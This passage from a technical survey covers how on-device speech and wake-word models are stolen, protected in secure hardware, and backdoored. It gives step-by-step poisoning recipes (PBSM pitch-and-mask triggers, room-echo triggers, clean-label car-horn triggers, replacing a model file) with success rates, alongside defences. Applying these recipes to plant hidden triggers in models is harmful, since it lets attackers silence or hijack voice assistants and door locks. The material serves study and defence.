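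That objection is weaker for wake-word detection, because anyone within earshot can supply the input. It still applies to attacks that require altering the app on the victim's phone. Most of the research in the survey concerns image classification, so it provides little direct evidence about speech.

### Disguising the model

Developers can make a stolen model harder to understand. *SoK* calls this obfuscation and describes several versions:

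- ModelObfuscator renames and rearranges parts of the network and adds layers that do nothing useful. It slows the model by only about 1%, but uses about 20% more memory and makes the app 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger.
- DynaMO changes the weights of layers in such a way that the correct values appear only when particular layers run together. In one test it reduced the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 99% to 53%, and it used 28% more memory.
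- CustomDLCoder replaces the model file with program code that performs the same calculation, so there is no model file to find.

None of these would be easy to add to a microcontroller, where the whole program may have to fit into one or two megabytes of storage. All of them must also leave the model giving the right answers, so an attacker who watches it run can recover some of what is hidden. Even an attacker who doesn't understand the model can run it on a computer and read its scores. Obfuscation may therefore stop the attacker from getting a gradient but still allow fast, private testing.

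Another approach, MMGuard, ties the model to its app. The app derives a key from its own digital signature, and without that key the model gives poor predictions. The app also won't run if somebody has altered the model. The method worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to a model's startup time. That delay would be tolerable for a detector that starts once and then runs all day. But the app must create the key on the phone, where the owner can watch.

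### Watermarks that can prove theft

A watermark can help a vendor prove that somebody copied its model, though it does not prevent the copying. It is a deliberate backdoor that makes the model give a particular wrong answer when the input contains a secret mark. If a rival's product gives the same wrong answer to the same marked inputs, it probably contains a copy. The vendor only needs to query the product, so the test can work even if the thief has encrypted the model.

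Vendors normally add watermarks during training. Huang and colleagues designed THEMIS so that an app store could add them later, without the training data. Their program extracts the model from the app, converts it into a form that allows changes, adjusts one layer and puts the model back. In a typical classifier, the last layer calculates a score for each possible answer:

z = h × W + b

Here h is the description of the input that the earlier layers have produced, W is the layer's table of weights, and b is a list of constants. Suppose that a marked picture of a dress scores 5 for "dress", 2 for "shirt" and 1 for "coat", and that the watermark answer is "coat". (The numbers are invented.) The program swaps the first and last scores, which gives 1, 2 and 5. It does the same for many marked pictures and then calculates new weights:

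W′ = H⁺ × (Z′ − b)

H contains the descriptions of all the marked pictures, Z′ contains their swapped scores, and H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, which gives the closest fit when no exact solution exists. The calculation doesn't use gradients, so it works on models whose format doesn't support them.

After testing 100 marked and 100 unmarked models, the team decided to treat a suspect model as a copy if it gave the watermark answer to more than 40% of marked inputs. Their marked image models gave that answer to at least 80% of them. The models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary inputs when the program had plenty of suitable pictures, but as much as 12.76 points when it had no information about what the model's answers stood for and had to make up its own data.

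The program watermarked models in 327 of the 403 apps. It failed on the others because they were protected against modification or used unfamiliar encryption. Since it has to extract a model before marking it, it can protect only models that a thief could extract in the same way. The team also tested it on two text classifiers, but not on audio.

A wake-word detector would be awkward to watermark. It has only two possible outputs, and almost every sound produces "no wake word", so getting that output from an arbitrary marked sound would not show that the model had been copied. The mark would have to be either a sound that wakes the device without the wake word or one that stops it from responding when someone says the wake word. Anyone who discovered the mark could use it to attack every device with that model.

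*SoK* adds that a thief may destroy the evidence by converting the model to another format or filtering its inputs and outputs, while the copy still works normally. A watermark also helps only if the vendor can find and query the copy. An attacker who extracts a detector to design adversarial audio can keep the copy on a private computer and play only the finished sound in public.

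## Running a keyword model in protected hardware

On an ordinary phone, the operating system can read an encrypted model once it is decrypted to run. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by keeping the decrypted model in memory that the operating system can't read. In *OFFLINE MODEL GUARD*, Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues (2020) ran a small keyword model this way on a development board with an Arm chip like those in phones. The protection added about 2% to the running time.

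### How Offline Model Guard works

Arm's usual trusted execution environment (TEE), TrustZone, divides a processor into a "normal world" for Android and its apps and a "secure world" for a small trusted operating system. Bayerl and colleagues kept the model out of the secure world because TrustZone only weakly isolates the applications there from one another, and each added application gives attackers another way in. They used SANCTUARY, an earlier design that creates an enclave (a walled-off area of memory) in the normal world. TrustZone's memory controller lets only one processor core use that area, and that core runs only the enclave's code.

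The system then works in six steps:

1. The device loads the enclave's program into memory and locks it. The program contains no secrets yet, so the vendor can publish its source code.
2. SANCTUARY computes a cryptographic hash of that memory, a short number that changes if anything in the program changes. It signs the hash with a key whose certificate leads back to the device's manufacturer, and sends it to the vendor and the user. This is remote attestation, which proves to someone elsewhere what code a device is running.
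3. The vendor encrypts the model with a key for this enclave and this version of the model, then sends the encrypted file. The enclave can keep the file in ordinary storage.
4. If the user's licence is valid, the vendor sends the key and the enclave decrypts the model in its own memory. Because each version has its own key, an attacker can't bring back an older, weaker model.
5. The enclave asks the secure world for sound. The secure world reads the microphone and writes the samples into memory that it shares with the enclave, so Android never handles them.
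6. The model produces a label, such as "stop", which the enclave shows to the user or passes to an app.

After step 4 the enclave can process any number of sounds without contacting the vendor.

### What the vendor and the user have to trust

The vendor has to trust the chip, the manufacturer's signing keys, SANCTUARY and the software in the secure world, but not the phone's owner or Android. Bayerl and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the phone's ordinary software but doesn't attack the hardware itself, for example by measuring its power consumption. That is a large assumption when the attacker may be the phone's owner, who has physical access to it.

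The user has to trust the same hardware and software, plus the enclave's program. If its source code is public, experts can check that the program doesn't send recordings anywhere, and attestation shows that the phone is running that program. But the model stays hidden, so the user can only find out what it responds to by playing sounds to it. The vendor can also disable the detector by refusing to send the key.

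### Measured accuracy and speed

The test model took up 49 kB and consisted of one convolutional layer with eight filters and one ordinary layer. Bayerl and colleagues tested it on 100 one-second clips from Speech Commands, ten for each of ten words:

| | Correct | Time for all 100 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 75% | 379 ms |
| In the enclave | 75% | 387 ms |

The equal accuracy suggests that the enclave performs the same calculation as the unprotected program. The team was not trying to maximize accuracy. It also left out the "silence" and "unknown word" classes, so the test does not measure false activations.

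The times don't include reading the microphone. Switching from the enclave to the secure world takes about 0.3 milliseconds. If switching back takes as long and the detector fetches sound every 20 milliseconds, the switches would use 0.6 of every 20 milliseconds, or 3% of the core's time. Fetching sound every 100 milliseconds would reduce that to 0.6%.

Energy use could be a bigger problem, and the team did not measure it. The model ran on a 2.4 GHz core that the enclave had to itself. The enclave can return the core to Android between requests and keep the enclave's memory locked, but a wake-word detector listens continuously, so it would keep the core occupied. Offline Model Guard would therefore suit a phone's second detector, which runs only after the low-power one has triggered. The first detector, which an attacker has to fool to silence the assistant, would need other protection.

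### Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture

Arm has since designed a more flexible TEE, the Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA). It protects whole virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. A hypervisor, the software that divides a processor among virtual machines, gives each realm memory and processor time but can't read the realm's contents.

*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) describes two TrustZone restrictions that Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) relaxes. OP-TEE, a common TrustZone system, offers 32 MB of memory, whereas the team ran a language model of about 1.2 GB in a CCA realm. SANCTUARY also requires trust in the secure world, but under CCA the secure world can't read a realm's memory. Protected access to graphics processors and other accelerators, which TrustZone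 systems usually lack, was still only planned for CCA.

The extra memory would make little difference to a wake-word detector, since 32 MB could hold the 49 kB model more than 600 times. It matters for a full speech recogniser, such as the 261 MB voice-recognition model in the CCA test, whose virtual machine needed 3.65 GB.

For each recognition, that model executed 6.71 billion instructions in a realm and 5.72 billion in an ordinary virtual machine, an overhead of 17%. The eight models in the study, which also included image classifiers and chat models, had overheads of 17–22%. Much of the overhead comes from timer interrupts, which take the processor out of the realm and need an additional layer of software to handle. Passing the sound in and the answer out took about 65% more instructions in the realm, but this was a tiny part of the total.

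No CCA chip existed yet, so Abdollahi and colleagues used Arm's Fixed Virtual Platform, a simulator that executes the same instructions as a real processor but doesn't model caches and memory access accurately. They therefore counted instructions rather than seconds and called the results preliminary. The 17% can't be compared with Offline Model Guard's 2%, which is a difference in time on a real board with a much smaller model. The 17% also excludes the overhead of the virtual machine itself, because both versions ran in one.

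### Which attacks the protection stops

The two systems protect the weights in similar ways, but Offline Model Guard reads the microphone through the secure world, while the CCA test system accepts recordings from an ordinary app.

| Attack | Offline Model Guard | CCA test system |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the stored model | Stops it | Stops it |
| Reading the model through the operating system | Stops it | Stops it |
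| Feeding in recordings as digital files | Stops it | Allows it |
| Training a copy from the responses | Slows it down | Allows it |
| Preventing the detector from running | Allows it | Allows it |
| Measuring power or electromagnetic emissions | Not covered | Not covered |
| Playing adversarial music, false wake words or ultrasonic commands | No effect | No effect |

Protected hardware can't stop attacks through sound because the model produces the same outputs there as on ordinary hardware, including the wrong ones. Music that makes a detector miss "Alexa" on ordinary hardware would make the same detector miss it in an enclave.

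Bayerl and colleagues connected the microphone to the enclave for privacy, and this also slows down copying the model, because an attacker has to play sounds aloud. Collecting 50,000 answers that way would take the 69 hours estimated earlier. An attacker who could feed files to the enclave would need just over three minutes, at 3.9 milliseconds a clip. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a vendor could also limit how many times a model runs. That works poorly for wake words, because a detector that makes 100 decisions a second reaches 50,000 in less than nine minutes of normal use.

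Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much an attacker can still learn from a model's answers when its weights are hidden. They used a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular item, such as one person's voice recordings, was in the model's training data. Against two image models, the attacker was right about 79% of the time on average with the weights and about 70% with only the labels the models chose. (The paper reports a reduction of 8.3 percentage points, but its table gives 8.6.) Hiding the weights left most of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

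Malicious software can also attack the system around the model. CCA doesn't guarantee that a realm will get any processor time, so software that controls the hypervisor can stop the detector from running without playing a sound. Offline Model Guard similarly depends on the operating system to start the enclave. If the enclave passes its label to an ordinary app, software that controls Android could also change "no wake word" to "wake word" in transit.

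A buyer who can't open the enclave has little more access to the model's weights than someone using a cloud model, so protected hardware weakens that part of the claim that on-device models are easier to attack. But the buyer can still test sounds without the vendor noticing.

### Leaks from protected hardware

Abdollahi and colleagues cite research showing that attackers have exploited serious vulnerabilities in TrustZone-based TEEs. Such a vulnerability could expose a model in Offline Model Guard, because its enclave trusts the secure world.

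Side channels can reveal information even when the isolation works. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, which programs often share. In a Prime+Probe attack, the attacker fills the cache with their own data, lets the model run, then times how long that data takes to reload. Slow loads show which parts of the cache the model used. *SoK* describes DeepCache, an attack that uses this pattern to work out a network's layers and their settings. SANCTUARY counters such attacks by keeping enclave data out of the shared cache and clearing the core's private cache before returning the core to Android.

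Physical attacks need other defences. GuardiaNN, one system in the survey, keeps the model encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only inside the secure world, which should also hinder an attacker who probes the memory chips. Encrypted memory can still leak information, because some kinds of encryption always turn the same value at the same address into the same encrypted value, so an observer can see when a value repeats. Abdollahi and colleagues cite two attacks that exploit encrypted data from protected neural networks, one to steal weights and the other to steal inputs.

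Large models create another problem, because many TEEs can't use the phone's accelerators. Some systems keep only part of the model inside the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary graphics processor, with the weights disguised. The disguise may be weak. For example, if it multiplies each row of weights by a secret number, (2, 1) might become (6, 3), which still points in the same direction. If the vendor started from a public model, an attacker can look for the public row whose direction is closest.

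The ArrowMatch attack recovered private weights of language models by comparing directions in this way. Its developers also proposed a defence, ARROWCLOAK, which randomises the directions and reconstructs the correct results inside the TEE. According to *SoK*, this takes 46% longer than sending the weights undisguised. A wake-word detector can avoid the problem by running entirely inside the TEE, since the test model needed only 4 milliseconds of one core's time per second of sound.

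### Siri and the Apple Watch

Apple appears to run at least part of Siri's wake-word detection in exclaves, which are services and data that the kernel, the core of the operating system, can't freely access. *Modern iOS Security Features* (Steffin and Classen, 2025) analyses iOS 18.4 and its exclaves. According to *Apple Exclaves*, they stay protected even if an attacker takes over the kernel, and they are active only on devices with A18, M4 or later chips, including the iPhone 16.

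Steffin and Classen's list of isolated components includes VoiceTriggerSecure, SecureVoiceTriggerAssets, SpeakerRecognitionKit and AOPVoiceTriggerSecure, where "AOP" probably stands for "always-on processor". SiriVoiceTriggerService is in the same group as the microphone and a buffer named "siri_history". The names suggest that the first detector, and perhaps the check on the owner's voice, runs in isolation, but they don't show exactly which models do or whether Apple keeps the weights secret.

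Isolating a detector also doesn't necessarily keep its weights secret. Steffin and Classen found these components by examining a copy of the phone's firmware, without breaking into a running exclave. If Apple ships the detector's weights unencrypted in the same files, an attacker could read them there. The researchers also used a research iPhone to try to record sound through an exclave from Apple's speech process. They started the microphone but received only zeros. They suspect a mistake in their own setup, so the result doesn't prove that the protection worked.

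Apple's newest watches, the Series 12 and Ultra 4, use exclaves to keep sound private when they listen for alarms, identify music and, from a later update, summarise conversations. Apple says that the operating system, the apps, the user and the company cannot access the raw audio inside the exclave. Audio enters the protected buffer only after a small model has checked whether anyone is speaking (Fortuna, 2026, *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*). For conversation summaries, the watch sends encrypted audio to the exclave in the owner's iPhone. The keys belong to the two devices and change over time (Privacy Guides, 2026, *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries*).

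Fortuna, who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, praises the design but treats Apple's statements as claims that need checking. Those statements are about recordings, so even if they are correct, they don't establish that an attacker couldn't copy the detector's weights.

A limited search found no similar evidence for Alexa or Google's assistant. Schönherr and colleagues took over a first-generation Echo and were able to access its wake-word models. *SoK* concludes that phones still lack widely used software that lets ordinary developers easily run models in a TEE.

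### Microcontrollers

Offline Model Guard uses Google's machine-learning library for microcontrollers, but it ran on a board with eight cores and 3 GB of memory rather than on a microcontroller. SANCTUARY and CCA are both poorly suited to microcontrollers, because SANCTUARY needs a spare core and a TrustZone memory controller, and CCA needs an Armv9-A processor and a hypervisor.

Some newer microcontrollers have a smaller version of TrustZone that divides memory into secure and ordinary parts. The secure part could hold a 50 kB model if the chip also has room for the detector's working memory. But for many appliances, the realistic protection is to encrypt the stored model and block access through the debugging pins. Neither these measures nor ordinary TEEs stop an owner who records the chip's power consumption.

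### Secrecy as a defence

Security engineers usually design a system to remain safe even if attackers know everything about it except the keys. A detector that is safe only while its weights are secret doesn't meet that standard. Once the weights are stolen, the vendor can't make them secret again, whereas it could replace a stolen key. Offline Model Guard gives every device its own key, but all the keys may decrypt the same model, so breaking into one enclave could expose the detector in every unit sold.

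Keeping the target model's weights secret would also have done little to stop the adversarial music, the false wake words or the ultrasonic commands, because none of these attacks required the weights.

An enclave can be worth using even if it can be broken, because breaking into one takes more skill, equipment and time than copying a file. That may be enough to deter someone who wants to silence a neighbour's speaker. But an attacker only has to break in once to use the model against any number of identical devices, so secrecy deters large-scale attackers least. The real weights may also be of little help in an attack, in which case hiding them achieves little.

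Vendors can combine secrecy with adversarial training. In tests by Guimarães and colleagues, this training kept a small command model fairly accurate even when the attacker knew all its weights. Hiding that model as well could only make attacks harder, but hiding a weak model may keep customers from learning how easily it fails. An enclave might have kept Schönherr and colleagues from reporting the Echo's thresholds and how it handles near misses, although they could still have found its accidental triggers.

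## Backdoors planted in keyword models

An enclave can keep a keyword model secret, but it does not protect against sabotage that happened before the model was loaded. One form of sabotage is a backdoor, which stays inactive until the model's input contains the attacker's trigger. Unlike an adversarial example, a backdoor requires a change to the model, which the attacker can make by tampering with the training recordings or replacing the finished model file. Moving a model onto a device mainly makes the file easier to replace, since tampered recordings would plant the same backdoor in a cloud model.

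### Tying a raised voice to the wrong word

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PBSM*, planted backdoors in keyword-spotting models by altering a small share of the training clips. Their attacker can change the training data but doesn't know what kind of network the victim will train. The name stands for "pitch boosting and sound masking", and the attacker prepares each clip in four steps:

1. Raise the pitch of the whole clip by five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by 2^(5/12), or about 1.33.
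2. Find the loudest stretch of the clip, at least 200 milliseconds long.
3. Add a much shorter, sharp sound next to it, where the loud speech masks it.
4. Change the clip's label to the word that the trigger should produce, such as "left".

The victim then trains as usual, which means finding a network f that minimises

sum over normal clips of L( f(x), y ) + sum over altered clips of L( f(T(x)), "left" )

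where T(x) is a clip with the trigger added, and x, y and L are as in the first section. The altered clips may say "yes", "stop" or "go". All they have in common is the trigger, so the easiest way to reduce the loss on them is to associate the trigger with "left". The training set still contains far more normal recordings of those words with the right labels, so the network also learns to recognise them. A manufacturer that tests it on ordinary recordings will therefore notice almost nothing.

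Cai and colleagues used 23,682 Speech Commands clips of ten words, with nine tenths for training. Poisoning 1% of the training set means altering about 213 clips, or less than four minutes of sound. They altered between 50 and 500 clips and attacked three networks: a convolutional network, a version with an LSTM layer (which processes sound in order), and ResNet-18. With less than 1% of the data poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's word in close to 90% of cases on average. Accuracy on normal clips, originally about 95%, changed by an average of 0.64 percentage points.

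Poisoning the same percentage of a training set can take very different amounts of work. The open-source "Alexa" detector in the *FakeWake* study learned from 695 recordings, so 1% would be about seven clips, though that may be too few for a network to learn the backdoor. If a company trained on a million recordings, an attacker would have to get 10,000 altered clips into the set.

### What the hidden sound adds

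In a longer paper, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, tested the raised pitch with and without the short sound. They poisoned 1% of the data and measured the following on ten command words:

| Network | Accuracy, no backdoor | Accuracy, PBSM | Success, pitch only | Success, PBSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 93.7% | 93.3% | 80.7% | 92.1% |
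| ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 94.9% | 85.7% | 95.8% |
| KWT | 91.4% | 91.3% | 82.1% | 94.4% |
| EAT | 93.3% | 93.2% | 73.1% | 90.1% |

The short sound raised the success rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. According to the 2022 paper, convolutional layers readily learn a brief local pattern, while an LSTM more easily learns a change to the whole clip. Combining the two therefore suits an attacker who doesn't know the network's architecture.

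Attackers mask the short sound to hide it from people who check the recordings. None of the 20 volunteers in the 2022 study noticed it, and 19 found the clips natural and intelligible. But anyone who also reads the labels would notice a clip of "stop" labelled "left".

The attacker can avoid wrong labels by altering only clips in which the speaker says "left". In the 2023 tests this still worked 81% of the time, but it required poisoning 9% of the data. With ten words of roughly equal frequency, that is about nine in ten recordings of "left", so a reviewer might well notice that nearly everyone says the word in a raised voice.

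### What an attacker could do with it

An attacker who can play a high-pitched "yes" that the model classifies as "left" could usually play "left" itself, so the backdoor's advantage is that people in the room hear a harmless word. If the trigger makes a wake-word detector respond falsely, the sound must also get past any models that check the detection later, unless the manufacturer trained them on the same poisoned recordings. A backdoor that makes the first detector ignore the wake word avoids those checks.

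To silence a device in this way, the attacker must add the trigger to someone else's speech. PBSM is poorly suited to this because the attacker can't raise another person's pitch. *SPBA* (2025) distinguishes triggers that add a sound from triggers that change the voice itself, and only an added sound can be played over another person's speech. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) requires the trigger to be a sound that ordinary equipment can play and that works over any speech without simply drowning it out.

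### How much survives a loudspeaker and a room

Cai and colleagues also played PBSM clips through computer speakers half a metre from a phone, at about conversational volume. The attack succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with more than 90% for digital files. They suspect that the phone recorded the high-pitched part poorly. Their other attack, which converts the speaker's voice into someone else's, still worked 80% of the time.

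*Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this loss by using the room's echo as the trigger. The attacker estimates the echo from the room's size, its wall materials and the positions of the speaker and microphone. A neural network generates many similar echoes, which the attacker adds to training clips of one word that the product doesn't normally use. After training, saying that word in the chosen room produces the attacker's command, while the same echo has little effect on other words.

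| Trigger | Data poisoned | How the team tested it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBSM | 1% | Loudspeaker, 0.5 m | 53% |
| Converted voice | 1% | Loudspeaker, 0.5 m | 80% |
| Room echo | 10% | Loudspeaker, five rooms | 93–99% |
| Room echo | 10% | Five people speaking, 1.5 m | 43–95% |

The ranges for the echo cover three command-recognition networks, and the range for live speech also covers the different speakers. Accuracy on other speech fell by less than three points. The attack needed much more poisoned data than PBSM, and on one network it worked well only when at least 6% of the data was poisoned.

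The echo attack also depends on the room. In simulations with echoes measured in ten rooms, success fell to 37–69% in a room of similar size and materials, and to 2–43% in a dissimilar one. Rearranging all the furniture caused a large drop too. An attacker would have to choose the room before the manufacturer trained the model, which is conceivable for a system built for one office but hardly for a speaker sold in shops.

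*Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) tested an added, inaudible sound as a trigger on recognisers for wake words and voices, and reports success rates above 98.2% digitally and 81.0% over the air. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas and Conti (2021) used ultrasound to control an Android app after poisoning less than 1% of the training data. But their trigger needs audio sampled more than 40,000 times a second, so detectors that take 16,000 samples a second filter it out.

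Results for simple tones conflict. Chen and colleagues found that a tone lost much of its effect when played in a room, but *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% success against a command model in 30 recordings of audio played through a loudspeaker. Wang's team poisoned 20% of the training data, which may explain part of the difference.

An everyday sound can also be a trigger. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2026; first presented in 2022) reports nearly 100% success with 5% of the data poisoned. Such a backdoor can fire when the sound occurs by chance, with no attacker present. This makes it more harmful, but a vendor that tests its detector on thousands of hours of household sound is also more likely to discover it.

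### Which products are exposed

Manufacturers that buy recordings, hire another company to train the model or start from a publicly available neural network all depend on work they can't fully check. The same is true of cloud services. The main difference is how quickly a vendor can replace the model after someone discovers a backdoor. It can replace a cloud model at once, but some devices may go months without an update.

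Compression makes testing for backdoors harder. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model on a device may differ from its source after compression and later adaptation. Researchers have also studied "quantization-conditioned" backdoors, which stay inactive until somebody converts the network to low precision. A manufacturer that tests only the full-precision version could miss one, so it needs to test the exact file it ships.

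People who train their own wake words with shared tools are probably more exposed to backdoors than large companies are. They often rely on someone else's training program, background recordings and pretrained network, and have only a small test set of their own. A malicious training program could add the trigger itself, so nobody would need to upload a suspicious recording.

An attacker who can replace the model file doesn't need access to the original training data. The steps would be:

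1. Copy the existing model from the device, or train one with the same inputs and outputs.
2. Train the backdoor into it on a private computer, with as many altered clips as necessary.
3. Write the new file over the old one.

Nobody inspects those clips, so they don't have to sound natural. The attacker might be a previous owner, a repairer or malicious software that can write to storage. Replacing a cloud model would require breaking into the vendor's servers, so local deployment adds this part of the threat. However, each replacement normally affects only one device, whereas poisoned training data can affect every unit sold.

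The watermarking experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that replacing models in phone apps is practical, because an attacker could plant a backdoor with the same steps used to add the watermark. None of these studies replaced the wake-word model in a commercial speaker.

An attacker who controls the whole device may have little use for a backdoor, since recording directly from the microphone would reveal more. Replacing the model is most useful when the attacker can change data files but not programs, or wants the tampering to go unnoticed.

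### Inspecting the data and repairing the model

Chen and colleagues tried an automatic method that discards the 15% of training examples with the most unusual internal features. It removed only 1.2% of the echo-poisoned command clips, while human listeners identified about 22%.

Repairing the trained model works better but can reduce its accuracy. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean recordings to try to remove its response to the trigger. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 on a tenth of the clean training data, and the PBSM attack still succeeded more than 45% of the time. Pruning removes parts of the network that are inactive on normal speech. It lowered ordinary accuracy almost as much as it lowered the attack's success rate, which suggests that both depend on the same parts of the network.

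Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, observed that the parts of a network responsible for a backdoor tend to have large gradients even on clean speech. They therefore fine-tuned with a penalty on the gradient:

new loss = L + λ × size of the gradient of L

Here the gradient is with respect to the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used 5% of the clean training data, and compared the method with fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Against PBSM they found:

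| Network | Repair | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWT | None | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| KWT | Fine-pruning | 17.2% | 71.4% |
| KWT | Gradient penalty | 17.3% | 84.4% |
| EAT | None | 100% | 95.6% |
| EAT | Fine-pruning | 0% | 10.1% |
| EAT | Gradient penalty | 2.9% | 94.9% |

Fine-pruning made EAT useless, leaving it with 10% accuracy, no better than random guessing among ten words. The gradient penalty worked well on EAT but lowered KWT's accuracy by seven points. On a small convolutional network, the closest in the study to what a cheap device might run, it cut the average success rate of three other triggers from 99.6% to 32.2%, but also reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 80.6%. Small networks may be harder to repair because they have less spare capacity, but Zhou and colleagues don't test that explanation.

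### Checking each sound for a trigger

STEP leaves the model unchanged and looks for triggers in the incoming sound. One test mixes each clip with other speech, which normally changes the model's prediction but may not if a strong trigger is present. A second test adds noise, echo and similar distortions, which shouldn't change the prediction for a normal clip but can break a delicate trigger. STEP treats a clip as suspicious if its prediction changes unusually rarely in the first test or unusually often in the second.

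Wang and colleagues' defence missed about 11% of triggered clips and wrongly flagged about 11% of normal ones on two types of command model, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal. Each check runs the model 26 times, so, like other computationally heavy defences, it could run on a phone only after the wake-word detector had responded. Rejecting one genuine wake word in nine would also annoy most owners.

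A simpler filter, voice activity detection, checks whether a sound is speech. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), other researchers found that in the speech recogniser Whisper, it weakened a backdoor triggered by environmental sounds. The filter is unlikely to help when the trigger is a raised voice or an echo, because both are part of the speech.

### Signed model files and secure boot

A digital signature protects against someone replacing the model file. The manufacturer computes a hash of the model and signs it with a private key. Before loading the model, the device computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with the manufacturer's public key. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the device can refuse the altered file.

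An attacker who can rewrite the device's software could remove this check. Secure boot makes that harder by starting with code permanently stored in the chip. This code checks the signature of the first program before running it, that program checks the next, and the chain can continue up to the detector and its model. On a microcontroller, the model and the program are often in the same firmware file, so one signature can cover both. Hashing 50 kB at startup takes little computation, so signing is far more practical on such a chip than running the model 26 times per sound.

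The device must also refuse old versions, or an attacker could reinstall a genuine but weaker model. Checking a signature at startup doesn't stop somebody from changing the weights in memory afterwards. The signature also proves only who released the model, so if the manufacturer trained on poisoned recordings, it will sign a model that contains the backdoor.

None of the backdoor studies tests signing or secure boot on a voice assistant. The closest result is for MMGuard, which stops protected phone apps from running with an altered model. Custom wake words are harder to protect, because a device that accepts its owner's model can't require the manufacturer's signature. The device could require the owner's approval for each new model and block later changes to it, but the owner would still have to trust the tool that made the model.

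## Local models that turn speech directly into actions

A wake-word detector only determines when an assistant should start processing speech. The assistant also needs intent detection, which maps an utterance to the action the speaker wants. In Fluent Speech Commands, a public dataset of smart-home commands, each intent consists of an action, an object and a location. According to *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2019), the dataset has 31 such combinations, including {activate, lights, none} for both "Turn on the lights" and "switch the lights on".

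Errors matter more at this stage than in wake-word detection. A false activation may send a recording to a server, but changing one of the three parts of an intent can turn "lock the front door" into "unlock the front door".

### Three routes from speech to a door lock

Suppose somebody says the wake word and then "unlock the front door". In the traditional design, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and a second model extracts the meaning. *End-to-end architectures for ASR-free spoken language understanding* (Palogiannidi, Gkinis and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this approach with newer designs.

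An end-to-end classifier replaces both models with one network. It picks the intent l that is most probable given the sound X, without writing a transcript:

intent = the l with the highest P(l | X)

An audio language model is a large language model that accepts sound as well as text. If its developers give it tools, it can write a tool call, which is a short structured text such as {unlock, front door} that ordinary software carries out.

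| Design | Path of the request | Where an error can be caught |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Wake word, transcript, intent, lock | At every step |
| End-to-end classifier | Wake word, intent, lock | At the wake word and the intent |
| Audio language model | Wake word (in some designs), tool call, lock | At the wake word, if there is one, and the tool call |

When one model transcribes speech and another works out the intent, transcription errors carry over to the intent model. Woszczyk, Lee and Demetriou (2021), in *Open, Sesame! Introducing Access Control to Voice Services*, measured this effect in Sesame, a chain of models that runs on an Android phone. Its smallest intent model identified the right Alexa function for 80.3% of commands when given perfect transcripts, but for 66.7% when given transcripts of speech played through a laptop's loudspeakers. That intent model took up 24.5 MB, while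 the whole chain took up about a gigabyte.

A single network avoids this problem and can be much smaller, although it usually needs a lot of training data, according to *Low-bit Shift Network for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2022). The network also leaves no transcript for a user or developer to check. A transcript helps more with accidental errors than with attacks, because if an attacker hides "unlock the front door" in a song and the recogniser picks it up, the transcript looks like a normal request.

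### Attacks on intent classifiers

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, attacked intent classifiers trained on Fluent Speech Commands. Each classifier consisted of a small final layer on top of a large, general-purpose speech model, either wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. The attacker knew nothing about the final layer or the task, so the team looked for a small change d that moved the large model's description z of the sound as far as possible from the original:

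maximise ‖ z(x + d) − z(x) ‖ over all d in S

They tested 100 clips at a time, three times over. The table gives the share of intents that the classifiers still got right:

| Change to the clip | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise at a similar level | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial, designed on the other model | 88.3% | 98.3% |
| Adversarial, designed on the same model | 55.7% | 69.7% |

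This is a rare direct comparison between an attacker who has the target's weights and one who has to use a different model. The attack worked much better with the weights, and against HuBERT the attack without them was hardly better than random noise. This supports the claim that exposing a model's weights makes adversarial audio easier to create. However, the attackers without the weights used an unrelated model, and a surrogate trained to imitate the target might have done better. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are also public, so an attacker could download either one without having to extract it from a device.

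The changes were hard to hear. Five listeners were asked which of two clips, one altered and one not, matched a third. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers fed the clips to the model as digital files rather than playing them aloud, and they only tried to make it choose any wrong intent, not a specific one. An attacker could use this method to make "unlock the front door" fail, but not to open the door.

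A backdoor can produce a chosen intent. Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, made a car horn turn "activate" into "deactivate" in an end-to-end intent model, without putting a wrong label on any training clip:

1. They took clips correctly labelled "deactivate" and altered them slightly until a similar model classified them as "activate".
2. They added a short car horn and kept the label "deactivate".
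3. The victim trained on these clips. The speech in them now resembled "activate", so the horn was the best clue to the label.

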